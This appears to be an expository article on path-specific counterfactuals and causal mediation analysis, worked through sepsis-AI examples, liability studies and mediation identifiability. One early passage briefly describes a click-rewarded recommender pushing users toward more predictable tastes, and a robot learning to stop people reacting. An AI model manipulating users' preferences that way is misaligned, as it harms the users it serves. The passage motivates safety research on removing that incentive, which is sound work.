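# Path-specific counterfactuals: separating what an AI did from what people did in response

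## The problem and the causal models it is stated in

Path-specific counterfactuals come from causal inference, the study of what causes what and by how much. An ordinary counterfactual describes what would have happened if some action had been different and everything downstream had reacted to the difference. A path-specific counterfactual describes what would have happened if the difference had travelled along some causal routes and not others. With AI systems, one route of particular interest runs through people. An AI acts, someone notices and responds, and the outcome depends on both the action and the response.

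A standard example is the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors treat partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with two decision-makers. An AI observes the patient's state and recommends a treatment. A clinician sees both the patient and the recommendation, and either accepts it or overrides it with another treatment. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C, the patient did badly, and an analyst finds that recommending treatment E would have raised the chance of recovery. This could be true because E is the better treatment for this patient. It could also be true if E is no better than C, but the clinician would have responded to that recommendation by choosing a third treatment that worked.

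Real clinicians do adjust AI recommendations. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, asked 228 US critical care physicians to choose treatments in written descriptions of difficult cases, after five sepsis experts had rated every option. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation made an optimal choice in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI advice. Following the recommendation every time would have produced an optimal choice in only 31.8%. When the advice was poor, many physicians chose a plan that was similar to the recommended one but better. So an evaluator who scores only the recommendations will conclude that the AI is worse than the doctors, while one who scores the decisions made with its help will find no harm and possibly a benefit (the gap between 56.3%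 and 47.1% was not statistically significant). Both evaluators have correct figures, but they disagree about how much of the physicians' thinking to attribute to the AI. The experts rated decisions, not outcomes, so the study doesn't show how many patients would have recovered.

### Why anyone wants the two apart

One reason to separate what an AI did from what people did in response is to assign responsibility after a failure. Liability generally requires a but-for cause, conduct without which the injury would not have happened, and there are at least two candidates when an AI and a person both contributed. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave participants a story in which a user orders an AI to hack bank accounts and it obeys. Participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI, 82 against 62 on a 100-point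 scale, even though their estimates of how likely the loss would have been without the user and without the AI did not differ significantly. The law also does not allow an AI system to be a defendant. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, found that 36% of their 199 mock jurors put some fault on the AI itself. When those jurors learned that they could not, they often moved the AI's share to the user or the victim, in 27% to 73% of their records depending on how one counts. Legislators have not settled the matter either. New EU product liability rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), but the EU's separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive has been abandoned, and Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls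 for a replacement.

Designers also want to limit an agent's side effects, the changes it makes to the world that its task did not call for. They can reduce the agent's reward when the world ends up far from where it would have been if the agent had, say, done nothing. If this penalty covers every change, a delivery robot that takes a new street loses reward when the shopkeepers there move their displays in response. A robot trained this way might learn to favour actions that keep people from reacting at all. Excluding effects that run through people would fix this, but it would also exclude the panic that a badly behaved robot causes in a crowd, which most people would want the penalty to cover.

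An agent can also get its results by changing people. A content recommender that is rewarded for clicks can serve the tastes its users have, or it can push them towards tastes that are easier to predict. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes rewarding a system only for effects that do not pass through the users' preferences, so that it gets no reward for changing them. This avoids having to specify which preferences people ought to have. Unlike an agent under a side-effect penalty, such an agent does not try to keep preferences as they are. It may well change them incidentally, but it has no incentive to change them as a way of getting reward.

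### Graphs, equations and noise

All three uses rely on causal graphs. A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another when the first is a direct cause of the second. In the sepsis case, the patient's state has arrows to the recommendation, the clinician's decision and the outcome. The recommendation has arrows to the decision and the outcome, and the decision has an arrow to the outcome. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables the graph includes. The arrow from recommendation to outcome means only that this influence passes through no other node in the graph, and a more detailed graph, with a node for the nurse who sets up the drip, might replace that arrow with two. A missing arrow is a stronger assumption than an arrow, because it rules out any direct influence between two variables. The graphs here are acyclic, meaning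 that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point.

A graph shows what affects what and leaves out how. A structural causal model fills that in with a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term:

$$V_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i)$$

Here $PA_i$ stands for the direct causes of $V_i$ (its "parents" in the graph) and $U_i$ for its noise term. The sign $:=$ means that the right-hand side determines the left, so we cannot rearrange the equation as in ordinary algebra.

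A variable's noise term collects everything that affects the variable but is left out of the model, such as a patient's genes or how tired the clinician is. The word "noise" is slightly misleading, because these factors need not be random in any deep sense. Once every noise term has a value, the equations fix every other variable, so one full setting of the noise terms describes one particular case, with a specific patient, clinician and night. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) calls such a setting a "context". The model also includes a probability distribution over the noise terms, which describes how common the different cases are. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the noise terms are independent of one another, which excludes any hidden factor that influences two of the variables at once.

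For a model small enough to work by hand, let $A$ be the litres of fluid that the AI recommends and $Y$ the patient's blood pressure some hours later, with invented numbers:

$$A := U_A$$

$$Y := 60 + U_Y \cdot A$$

The noise term $U_Y$ is the rise in pressure per litre recommended. We assume it equals 2 in half of all cases and 6 in the other half.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations as they are. For example, $do(A := 2)$ replaces the first equation with $A := 2$. The second equation still holds, so half the patients reach 64 and half reach 72, an average of 68. Under $do(A := 1)$ the values are 62 and 66, an average of 64. Intervening is different from looking up the patients for whom an AI happened to recommend two litres. In real hospital records, those patients may have been sicker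 to begin with, and their blood pressure would reflect their illness as well as the fluid.

Interventions of this sort describe a population. A counterfactual concerns one case, and it asks what would have happened in that very case, with the same noise terms, had a variable been different. Suppose the AI recommended two litres and the patient's pressure came out at 64. What would it have been after a recommendation of one litre? The calculation has three steps:

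1. Use what happened to recover the noise. Since 64 = 60 + 2 × $U_Y$, this patient's $U_Y$ is 2.
2. Change the action by replacing the first equation with $A := 1$.
3. Recompute with the noise held fixed, which gives 60 + 2 × 1 = 62.

The average under $do(A := 1)$, 64, is the wrong answer for this patient because it includes patients who respond strongly to fluid. Often the evidence is compatible with several values of the noise, so the calculation starts from a probability distribution over those values and the answer is also a probability.

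No experiment can check the figure of 62, because this patient has already received the two-litre recommendation and we can't go back and change it. The figure's accuracy depends on the equation used to calculate it. Two models can agree on the result of every possible intervention and still disagree about what would have happened to a given individual, so counterfactuals require stronger modelling assumptions than predictions about populations do.

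### The reference action and the total effect

An effect is a comparison, so it needs a second action to compare with. The reference action plays that part. The total effect is the change in the outcome when the AI's action replaces the reference action and everything else reacts. For an action $a$ and a reference action $a^*$ it is $Y_a - Y_{a^*}$ in a single case, where $Y_a$ means the value $Y$ takes under $do(A := a)$, and the average of that difference in a population. With one litre as the reference, the total effect of recommending two litres is +2 for the patient above and +4 on average. With no fluid as the reference, it is +4 for the same patient. "The effect of the AI's recommendation" has no value until somebody names the alternative. (Triantafyllou and colleagues subtract the other way round when they analyse a single case, taking the observed outcome away from the hypothetical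 one, so the signs flip.)

Blame can depend heavily on the reference chosen for comparison. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) compare humans deciding every case with a system in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a human. The combined system is blameworthy to the extent that it raises the probability of a wrong decision above the human-only level. An error that the humans would have made anyway counts as inevitable. Yet if the AI failed to flag such a case, Qi and colleagues still hold the AI and the designers of its flagging mechanism responsible, although by their own calculation flagging would have changed nothing. They judge the AI there by how it ought to have behaved, so a causal effect is only one input to their judgment of responsibility.

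A randomised experiment estimates the total effect, since the experimenter assigns the action and lets everybody respond as they normally would. The total effect is the right quantity for many decisions. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Anyone who wants to know how much good the drug does, given how people actually use aspirin, should look at the total effect. Similarly, a hospital can use the total effect to decide whether to install a sepsis AI among its present staff. But it learns little from the total effect about whether the AI's recommendations are good in themselves, or about what would happen if it retrained its clinicians to override them less.

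In the two-equation model, the clinician's behavior is included in $U_Y$. A $U_Y$ of 2 gives a total effect of +2, but it might mean either that the patient's body responded weakly to the fluid, or that the clinician distrusted the AI and gave a third of what it recommended to a patient who responds strongly. To tell these apart, the model needs a variable for what the clinician did.

### Whose response

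A human response is any variable that represents how people react to the AI, whether in their actions, beliefs or preferences. In the graph it is a node like any other, with arrows from the AI's action to it and from it towards the outcome. In practice, though, it matters a great deal who is reacting and how.

The clinician's override is the action of an overseer, someone given the authority to correct the AI. The correction usually leaves a record, which makes it comparatively easy to study. The clinician's influence on the outcome is also intended, so few hospitals would want to remove it, though after a death they may badly want to know how large it was.

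A user's beliefs or preferences are harder to handle. Nobody observes them directly, and changes to them can last well beyond the conversation or click that caused them. The user may also judge the result by those same beliefs or preferences. If a recommender shifts someone's taste in news, it also shifts what that person will count as a good recommendation, so their later satisfaction is poor evidence that the shift did no harm.

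A third party can react to what an AI did without ever having dealt with the AI. Pearl mentions a firm that wonders whether to hide a decision from a competitor, and so needs to ask what the decision would achieve if the competitor didn't react. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a third party's reaction in an experiment with more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital. Randomly chosen patients got access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot nearly always attached warnings when it discussed antibiotics or traditional Chinese medicine, and it recommended diagnostic tests freely. The physicians took no part in those conversations, but their decisions changed. Access lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23%, even though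 only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it. These are total effects, with "no access" as the reference action. The chatbot probably changed what patients believed, which then changed what physicians decided. The effects were concentrated among physicians who described themselves as open to patients' input, and were small among those who stressed their own authority.

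## How an effect is split into a direct part and a part through people

The sepsis case will do again, now with a separate node for the clinician's response and with invented numbers that are easy to check by hand. The AI recommends either fluids alone ($A = 0$) or fluids with an early vasopressor ($A = 1$). To keep things simple, the clinician always gives the recommended treatment and decides only whether to order extra monitoring ($H = 1$) or not ($H = 0$). Clinicians watch patients on vasopressors more closely, so the chance of extra monitoring is 0.2 when the AI recommends fluids and 0.7 when it recommends the vasopressor. The outcome $Y$ is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. The chance of recovery depends on both the treatment and the monitoring:

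| | No extra monitoring | Extra monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Fluids alone | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Vasopressor | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The vasopressor helps much more when someone is watching the patient's blood pressure and adjusting the dose. The noise terms are independent, so whatever makes one clinician more cautious than another is unrelated to how the patient's body responds.

Under the fluids recommendation, average recovery is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.44. Under the vasopressor recommendation, it is 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.78. With fluids as the reference action, the total effect is 0.78 − 0.44 = 0.34. Some of this effect comes from the drug and some from the extra monitoring that the recommendation prompted.

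### Fixing the response by hand

The simplest way to take the clinician out of the comparison is to hold the monitoring at one value and change only the recommendation. The result is the controlled direct effect. For a fixed response $h$ it is

$$CDE(h) = E[Y_{a,h}] - E[Y_{a^*,h}]$$

where $Y_{a,h}$ is the value $Y$ takes when we set both $A$ and $H$ by hand, and $E$ denotes an average over cases. Without extra monitoring the controlled direct effect of the vasopressor recommendation is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. With it, the effect is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. A hospital that plans to make the monitoring compulsory should look at the second figure. Pearl calls this way of thinking "prescriptive", because it suits someone who intends to dictate the value of the variable in the middle.

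Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect does not, in general, give the part that passes through people. Suppose the AI had no influence on monitoring, and 20% of patients got it whatever the AI recommended. The total effect would be 0.58 − 0.44 = 0.14. Subtracting the controlled direct effect without monitoring, 0.10, leaves 0.04, even though none of the effect passed through the clinician. The 0.04 arises because the vasopressor works better for the patients who were going to get monitoring anyway. We also can't define a "controlled indirect effect" by holding something else fixed, because there is no variable on the arrow from $A$ to $Y$ to hold.

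The remainder measures only how much of the effect would disappear if somebody controlled the response. In the example, banning extra monitoring would cut the effect of the recommendation from 0.34 to 0.10, or by 71%. Requiring extra monitoring for everyone would cut the effect only to 0.30, or by 12%. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, studied the medical version of this quantity, which is the fraction of exposure-caused disease that doctors could prevent by controlling an intermediate condition.

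### Letting clinicians respond as they would have

Usually nobody plans to dictate the human response, and we want to know what the AI's recommendation achieves when different clinicians respond in their own usual ways. So we give each patient the monitoring they would have had under one of the two recommendations, rather than fixing monitoring at the same value for everyone. Let $H_0$ be the monitoring a particular patient would get after a fluids recommendation, and $H_1$ the monitoring after a vasopressor recommendation. Then $Y_{1,H_0}$ is the outcome if the patient receives the vasopressor but the clinician monitors as they would have after recommending fluids was the AI's choice. This is a nested counterfactual, because the answer to one what-if question ("how would the clinician have responded?") becomes an input to another.

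The natural direct effect changes the AI's action and keeps the response as it would have been under the reference action:

$$NDE = E[Y_{a,H_{a^*}}] - E[Y_{a^*}]$$

The natural indirect effect does the opposite. It keeps the AI's action at the reference and changes the response to what it would have been under the new action:

$$NIE = E[Y_{a^*,H_a}] - E[Y_{a^*}]$$

Both are easy to compute here because the noise terms are independent. Knowing that a clinician would have ordered monitoring doesn't help us further predict how that patient would fare on the vasopressor, so we can weight the recovery rates in the table by the chance of monitoring. For $Y_{1,H_0}$ this gives 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.58, so the natural direct effect is 0.58 − 0.44 = 0.14. This is the average of the two controlled direct effects, 0.10 and 0.30, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. For $Y_{0,H_1}$ we get 0.3 × 0.40 +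 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.54, so the natural indirect effect is 0.54 − 0.44 = 0.10.

A hospital could in principle create both situations by deceiving its clinicians. If the pump delivered the vasopressor while the chart showed fluids alone, average recovery would be 0.58. If the chart showed the vasopressor while the pump delivered only fluids, average recovery would be 0.54. Either deception would be unethical, but Pearl gives a commercial example that firms might consider. A firm bluffs a competitor into believing it has made some decision, while secretly telling its own staff to ignore that decision. The profit from the bluff is a natural indirect effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues use the same construction for a single sepsis decision, where the patient's outcome follows treatment C, which the AI actually recommended, while the clinician reacts as if the AI had recommended treatment E.

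Robins and Greenland defined such effects before Pearl, calling them "pure" direct and indirect effects. Pearl renamed them "natural", as *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) recounts. Robins and Greenland concluded that when the exposure and the intermediate variable interact, even an experiment that randomises both cannot separate the two effects. To measure $Y_{1,H_0}$ directly, an experimenter would have to see how the clinician responds to a fluids recommendation, then go back in time and give the same patient the vasopressor with that response. According to *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014), researchers then neglected natural effects for nine years because they thought the effects had no empirical content, until Pearl's 2001 paper gave conditions under which researchers can determine them from data. Those conditions include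 assumptions that no experiment can test.

### Pearl's procedure for any set of arrows

The natural direct and indirect effects are special cases of a more general quantity, the path-specific effect. Pearl defines it by switching arrows on and off, where the controlled direct effect fixes variables. As a procedure, it goes like this:

1. Choose an action $a$, a reference action $a^*$, and the set of arrows along which the new action should be felt. Call this set $g$.
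2. Take one case and run the model under $a^*$. Write down the value of every variable.
3. Run the model again under $a$ with the same noise, working through the variables in causal order. In each equation, use the new value of a cause if the arrow from that cause is in $g$. Otherwise use the value from step 2.
4. Subtract the outcome in step 2 from the outcome in step 3. This is the path-specific effect in that case.
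5. Do the same for the other cases and average the results, weighting each case by how common it is.

In symbols, step 3 replaces each equation $f_i$ with

$$f_i^*(pa_i, u) = f_i\big(pa_i(g),\ pa_i^*(\bar{g}),\ u\big)$$

Here $pa_i(g)$ denotes the new values of the causes whose arrows are in $g$, and $pa_i^*(\bar{g})$ denotes the values of the remaining causes under the reference action.

The clinician model has arrows from recommendation to monitoring, from recommendation to recovery, and from monitoring to recovery. If $g$ contains only the arrow from recommendation to recovery, the monitoring equation receives the old recommendation and the recovery equation receives the new one, so the procedure returns the natural direct effect, 0.14. If $g$ contains the two arrows that run through monitoring, it returns the natural indirect effect, 0.10. If $g$ contains all three arrows, it returns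 the total effect, 0.34. If $g$ contains only the arrow from recommendation to monitoring, it returns zero, because the change reaches the clinician but does not affect recovery.

The general definition also covers effects that pass through a longer chain of people. Suppose a nurse adjusts the drip based on both the AI's recommendation and the monitoring the clinician ordered. We might want to isolate the effect that passes from the recommendation to the clinician, then to the nurse, and then to the patient. Holding the clinician or the nurse fixed would remove this effect, because both have to change to carry it. Pearl's procedure instead controls what each of them responds to. The clinician responds to the new recommendation. The nurse responds to the new monitoring but the old recommendation. The patient receives the nurse's new adjustments with the old treatment and the old monitoring.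 Monitoring therefore has two values in the same calculation, one for the nurse and one for the patient, which makes this effect much harder to estimate than the two natural effects.

The result still depends on which nodes the graph includes. If some clinicians overrode the AI and the graph had no node for overrides, the analyst would count the effect of those overrides as part of the direct effect, even though they are a human response, like the monitoring.

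### Why the two parts do not add up

The natural direct effect is 0.14 and the natural indirect effect is 0.10. Together they make 0.24, which falls 0.10 short of the total effect. To see where the rest went, it helps to set out average recovery for each combination of treatment and clinician behaviour:

| | Clinicians monitor as after a fluids recommendation | Clinicians monitor as after a vasopressor recommendation |
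|---|---|---|
| Patient receives fluids alone | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Patient receives the vasopressor | 0.58 | 0.78 |

We can get from 0.44 to 0.78 in two ways. If we change the treatment first and the clinicians second, we go through 0.58, so the treatment accounts for 0.14 and the clinicians for 0.20. If we change the clinicians first and the treatment second, we go through 0.54, so the clinicians account for 0.10 and the treatment for 0.24. Both routes add up to the total effect of 0.34, but the share that passes through people is 59% on the first route and 29% on the second.

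The 0.10 that changes hands is the interaction between the AI's recommendation and the clinician's response. One equation reproduces all four recovery rates in the first table:

$$E[Y \mid A, H] = 0.40 + 0.10A + 0.20H + 0.20AH$$

The last term is the extra benefit of having the vasopressor and the monitoring together, beyond the sum of their separate benefits. The vasopressor recommendation raises the chance of monitoring by 0.5, so it produces 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 of extra recovery that needs both the drug and the clinician's change of behaviour. We attribute this 0.10 to whichever we change second, the drug or the clinician's behaviour.

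The problem is easiest to see in a single patient whose clinician would order monitoring only for the vasopressor, and who recovers only with both the vasopressor and monitoring. If the recommendation changes from fluids to the vasopressor, the patient recovers instead of dying, a total effect of 1. Yet the natural direct effect is 0, because the vasopressor doesn't save this patient without monitoring, and the natural indirect effect is also 0, because monitoring doesn't save the patient without the vasopressor. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a pharmacological example with the same structure. A drug activates certain proteins in the body, then works with them against the disease. Neither the drug nor the active proteins have any effect on the disease without the other, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero although the treatment works.

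If the last term of the equation were zero, the two routes would give the same answer. This always happens in linear models without interactions, such as

$$H := \alpha A + U_H, \qquad Y := \beta A + \gamma H + U_Y$$

For a one-unit change in $A$, the direct effect is $\beta$ and the indirect effect is $\alpha\gamma$, whichever path we change first. Psychology researchers have long estimated indirect effects by multiplying two regression coefficients this way. Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, list the conditions under which the product equals a causal effect. One is that there is no interaction, which they regard as too restrictive. They also found that fewer than 4% of the mediation studies they were reviewing in leading psychology and psychiatry journals used causal mediation methods. Multiplying coefficients gives a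 single figure for the human share only because the model assumes there is no interaction. That would be a poor assumption for clinicians working with an AI, where the point is often that each makes the other more useful.

With more mediators, there are more orders in which we can switch the paths. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, consider two mediators that, like the clinician and the nurse, form four paths from the exposure to the outcome. They define natural path-specific effects by switching one path at a time, starting with the direct one. But we can switch four paths in 24 orders, and the effect of any one path can take up to eight values, depending on which of the other three we have already switched.

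### Data cannot choose the order

A larger study would not settle whether the human share is 29% or 59%. Both shares come from the same table of probabilities, so better data would only make both more precise. Even if a hospital could observe every patient under all four combinations of treatment and clinician behaviour, it would find probabilities of 0.44, 0.54, 0.58 and 0.78, and could still use them to calculate either share.

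The two figures measure different things, though. Pearl distinguishes the part of an effect that is "owed to" mediation from the part that mediation "explains". The part owed to mediation is what we would lose if the mediator stopped responding to the action, which is 0.20 in the clinician example. The part mediation explains is what would remain if the action worked only through the mediator, which is 0.10. Pearl's example is a hypothetical training programme for students that also encourages them to do more homework. The programme raises the pass rate by 46 percentage points. If the students had not increased their homework, the gain would have been 32 points, so 30% of the effect is owed to homework. But more homework without the programme would have produced only 3.5 points, less than 8% of the effect. A school board that hopes to replace the programme with a cheaper homework campaign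 needs the smaller figure, while one worried that students will stop doing the extra homework needs the larger.

If the hospital wants to know what it would lose by training its clinicians to treat the AI's two recommendations alike, the answer is 0.20. If it wants to know how much of the benefit it could get by changing the monitoring and leaving patients on fluids, the answer is 0.10. Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart recommend that researchers choose effects this way, by first deciding what they want to learn. This approach helps less with judging how much credit or blame the clinician deserves, because neither counterfactual is obviously the relevant one and choosing between them is partly a moral decision.

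Some researchers avoid the gap by defining the natural indirect effect as the total effect minus the natural direct effect, so that the parts always add up. Pearl objects that the two parts then start from different conditions. In the example, the direct part (0.14) would describe a change for patients whose clinicians behave as they would after a fluids recommendation, while the indirect part (0.20) would describe a change for patients already on the vasopressor. The objection is sound if the aim is to compare the two routes on equal terms. If the aim is percentages that add up to 100, researchers have to pick an order. Averaging the two orders also gives parts that add up, with 0.19 for the treatment and 0.15 for the clinicians, but weighting the orders equally is itself a convention.

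### Reporting the interaction separately

An analyst can also count the interaction separately, which splits the effect into three parts: 0.14 direct, 0.10 through the clinician, and 0.10 that needs both. A four-part version divides the direct 0.14 into the controlled direct effect without monitoring (0.10) and the 0.04 that arises because some patients would have had monitoring anyway. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026), which deals with survey experiments that vary several attributes of a hypothetical option at once, points out that the four-part split does not depend on nested counterfactuals. That removes one concern about the split, but the parts still can't be observed in a single patient, because the part that needs both depends on how one clinician would have responded to two different recommendations.

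The four-part split also involves an arbitrary choice, which is the level of monitoring to start from. If we start from universal monitoring, the controlled direct effect is 0.30 and the 0.04 part becomes −0.16, which corrects for the patients who would not have had monitoring. The other two parts stay at 0.10 each.

Statisticians often treat the part that needs both as a nuisance. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue that it can describe something real. They compare two kinds of damage to the body. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer if the reflux continues but heals if it stops. The damage matters only while its cause is present, so the effect is an interaction. High doses of radiation damage the reproductive organs, which causes infertility even after the radiation ends,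 so the effect passes through the damage alone. The same distinction applies to people's responses. Monitoring that helps only while the patient is on the recommended drug belongs to the interaction. If a recommendation leads a clinician to notice an unrelated infection, the benefit passes through the clinician alone, because it would remain even if the patient never got the drug. A single figure for "the effect through people" doesn't show this difference, so the three-part report seems the better default when the interaction is large.

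### Changing the reference action

Like the total effect, all of these figures depend on the reference action. Suppose the hospital's AI already recommends vasopressors and the hospital is considering a return to fluids. The vasopressor recommendation is now the reference, and the total effect of the change is −0.34. Pearl's formulas give a natural direct effect of 0.54 − 0.78 = −0.24 and a natural indirect effect of 0.58 − 0.78 = −0.20. By the same formula as before, the share of the effect that goes through people is now 59% instead of 29%, although nothing about the patients, the clinicians or the AI has changed. Swapping the two actions is equivalent to reversing the order of the split, except that the signs change. Pearl proves that, in general, the total effect of a change equals its natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. For the change from fluids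 to vasopressors, that is 0.14 − (−0.20) = 0.34.

A third action can serve as the reference as well. Farquhar and colleagues note that a path-specific effect exists for any default action, although some defaults are more useful than others once a designer trains an agent on the result. Suppose the alternative to the vasopressor recommendation is no recommendation at all. Left to themselves, let us say, clinicians choose a mixture of treatments and order extra monitoring for half of their patients, who recover with probability 0.50 without the monitoring and 0.70 with it. Average recovery is then 0.60, and the same calculations give:

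| | Reference: AI recommends fluids | Reference: AI recommends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Direct effect, changing the treatment first | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Mediated effect, changing the clinicians second | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Mediated effect, changing the clinicians first | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Direct effect, changing the treatment second | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Interaction | 0.10 | 0.04 |
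| Share through people | 29% or 59% | 22% or 44% |

Even the sign of the part through people can depend on the reference used for comparison. If clinicians would have monitored 90% of their patients without a recommendation, the AI's vasopressor recommendation makes them monitor fewer. Average recovery without a recommendation would be 0.68, and the total effect of the recommendation would be 0.10. The mediated effect would be −0.04 or −0.08, depending on the order, so the recommendation would help patients through the drug but harm them through the clinicians' response. A percentage share would not be meaningful because the direct effect is larger than the total. If the reference were the fluids recommendation instead, an evaluator would find that the same clinicians' response to the same vasopressor recommendation improved the outcome.

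## When data can tell the two parts apart

In the sepsis example, 0.58 is the average recovery of patients who receive the vasopressor while their clinicians monitor them as they would have after a fluids recommendation. Hospital records contain no such patients, because when the AI recommended the vasopressor, the clinician reacted to that, and nobody saw how the same clinician would have reacted to a fluids recommendation. We calculated 0.58 by multiplying recovery rates from one group of patients by monitoring rates from another, which was correct only because we had assumed independent noise terms.

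An effect is identifiable if the available data, together with the stated assumptions, fix its value. If two models fit all the data and give different values, the effect is not identifiable, and a larger sample won't help. This can happen even after an analyst has chosen a graph, a reference action and an order for the two changes.

### Joining two worlds

The assumption behind the multiplication is cross-world independence. In the notation of the sepsis example it is

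$$Y_{1,h} \perp H_0 \quad \text{for every } h$$

where $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of". Here $Y_{1,h}$ belongs to a world where the AI recommends the vasopressor, and $H_0$ to a world where it recommends fluids. Knowing whether the clinician would have ordered extra monitoring after a fluids recommendation must not help us predict how the patient would fare on the vasopressor. Given this, and no ordinary confounding, we can write

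$$E[Y_{1,H_0}] = \sum_h E[Y \mid A=1, H=h]\; P(H=h \mid A=0)$$

and a trial that randomises the recommendation supplies every term on the right. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, point out that structural causal models with independent noise terms contain the assumption automatically. $H_0$ depends only on the clinician's noise and $Y_{1,h}$ only on the patient's, so if those are independent, the two are independent across worlds as well. It is easy to make the assumption this way without noticing.

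For skilled clinicians it is a doubtful one. After a fluids recommendation, only 20% of patients get extra monitoring, and a good clinician might choose the fragile ones, who would also need it most on the vasopressor. Without the assumption, we can still say how far the two groups could overlap. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, give bounds for yes-or-no variables, which here amount to

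$$\sum_h \max\big(0,\ P(H_0=h)+P(Y_{1,h}=1)-1\big)\ \le\ P(Y_{1,H_0}=1)\ \le\ \sum_h \min\big(P(H_0=h),\ P(Y_{1,h}=1)\big)$$

After a fluids recommendation, 80% of patients would go without extra monitoring, and 50% of patients would recover on the vasopressor without that monitoring. Between 30% and 50% of patients must therefore belong to both groups. Similarly, 20% would get the monitoring and 90% would recover on the vasopressor with it, so the overlap is between 10% and 20%. Adding the two ranges puts average recovery between 0.40 and 0.70, and the natural direct effect between −0.04 and 0.26. Assuming independence gives a direct effect of 0.14. The rest of the total effect, which passes through the clinicians, is between 0.08 and 0.38, or 24% to 112% of the total.

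Unlike a confidence interval, these bounds would be just as wide with a million patients. Knowing more about the patients can narrow the bounds. For example, if extra monitoring never harms anyone on the vasopressor, the direct effect must be at least 0.06. Andrews and Didelez recommend reporting the bounds whenever possible, because wide bounds show how much of a precise answer comes from the assumptions.

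### Why critics object

The main objection to cross-world independence is that nobody could find out whether it is true. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that no physical experiment can ensure it. Robins and Greenland's remedy was a crossover trial in which the same person experiences both conditions and returns fully to the starting point in between. That might work for a cream that washes off, but it won't work if the patient has died or the clinician remembers the earlier recommendation.

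Analysts often check the assumption by asking whether the action affects a variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. Andrews and Didelez use an example about knee replacement to show that this check is not enough. Suppose researchers want to know how much of the surgery's benefit to quality of life comes from faster walking. A hidden gene damages the knee joint and slows people down, but surgery replaces the joint, so the gene no longer affects walking. The gene also makes surgical scars heal badly, which lowers quality of life only in people who have had surgery. The gene does not distort the relationship between walking and quality of life among people who have had surgery or among those who haven't. But the natural direct effect combines the walking speed a person would have without surgery with the quality of life they would have after it, and the gene influences both.

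Andrews and Didelez then measured the resulting error across 327,680 combinations of parameters. For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard formula was off by at most about 0.04 within the ranges they considered plausible. This is small in absolute terms, but in one of the worst cases the true direct effect was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017, less than a third of it. The bounds in that case ran from −0.424 to 0.566, so they contained the true effect but were too wide to show even whether it was positive or negative.

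How much the objection matters depends on the question. A hospital deciding how to set up its AI can usually replace the cross-world question with one an experiment can answer. An inquiry into a particular death has less choice, because it has to take some view of what would have happened to that patient, which no experiment can settle either.

### The recanting witness

Sometimes even independent noise terms aren't enough. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, found the exact condition. Take an action $Z$, an outcome $Y$ and a set $g$ of arrows along which the change should be felt. A variable $R$, other than $Z$ itself, is a recanting witness if

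- a directed path inside $g$ leads from $Z$ to $R$,
- a directed path inside $g$ leads from $R$ to $Y$, and
- another directed path leads from $R$ to $Y$ but is not inside $g$.

A variable $R$ is called a recanting witness if it must take its value under the new action along one path and its value under the reference action along another. The name compares $R$ to a witness who gives one account and then withdraws it. If such a variable exists, the path-specific effect is not identifiable, even from the results of every possible experiment on the variables in the graph. If none exists and the noise terms are independent, experiments do identify the effect.

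Avin and colleagues illustrate this with AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS. In their model, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use had stayed as it would have been without AZT. We can't answer this from the data, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, which makes it a recanting witness. We can answer the same question about painkillers, because in this model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

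In the sepsis model with a nurse, the clinician's monitoring is the recanting witness because it must take one value where it affects the nurse and another where it affects the patient.

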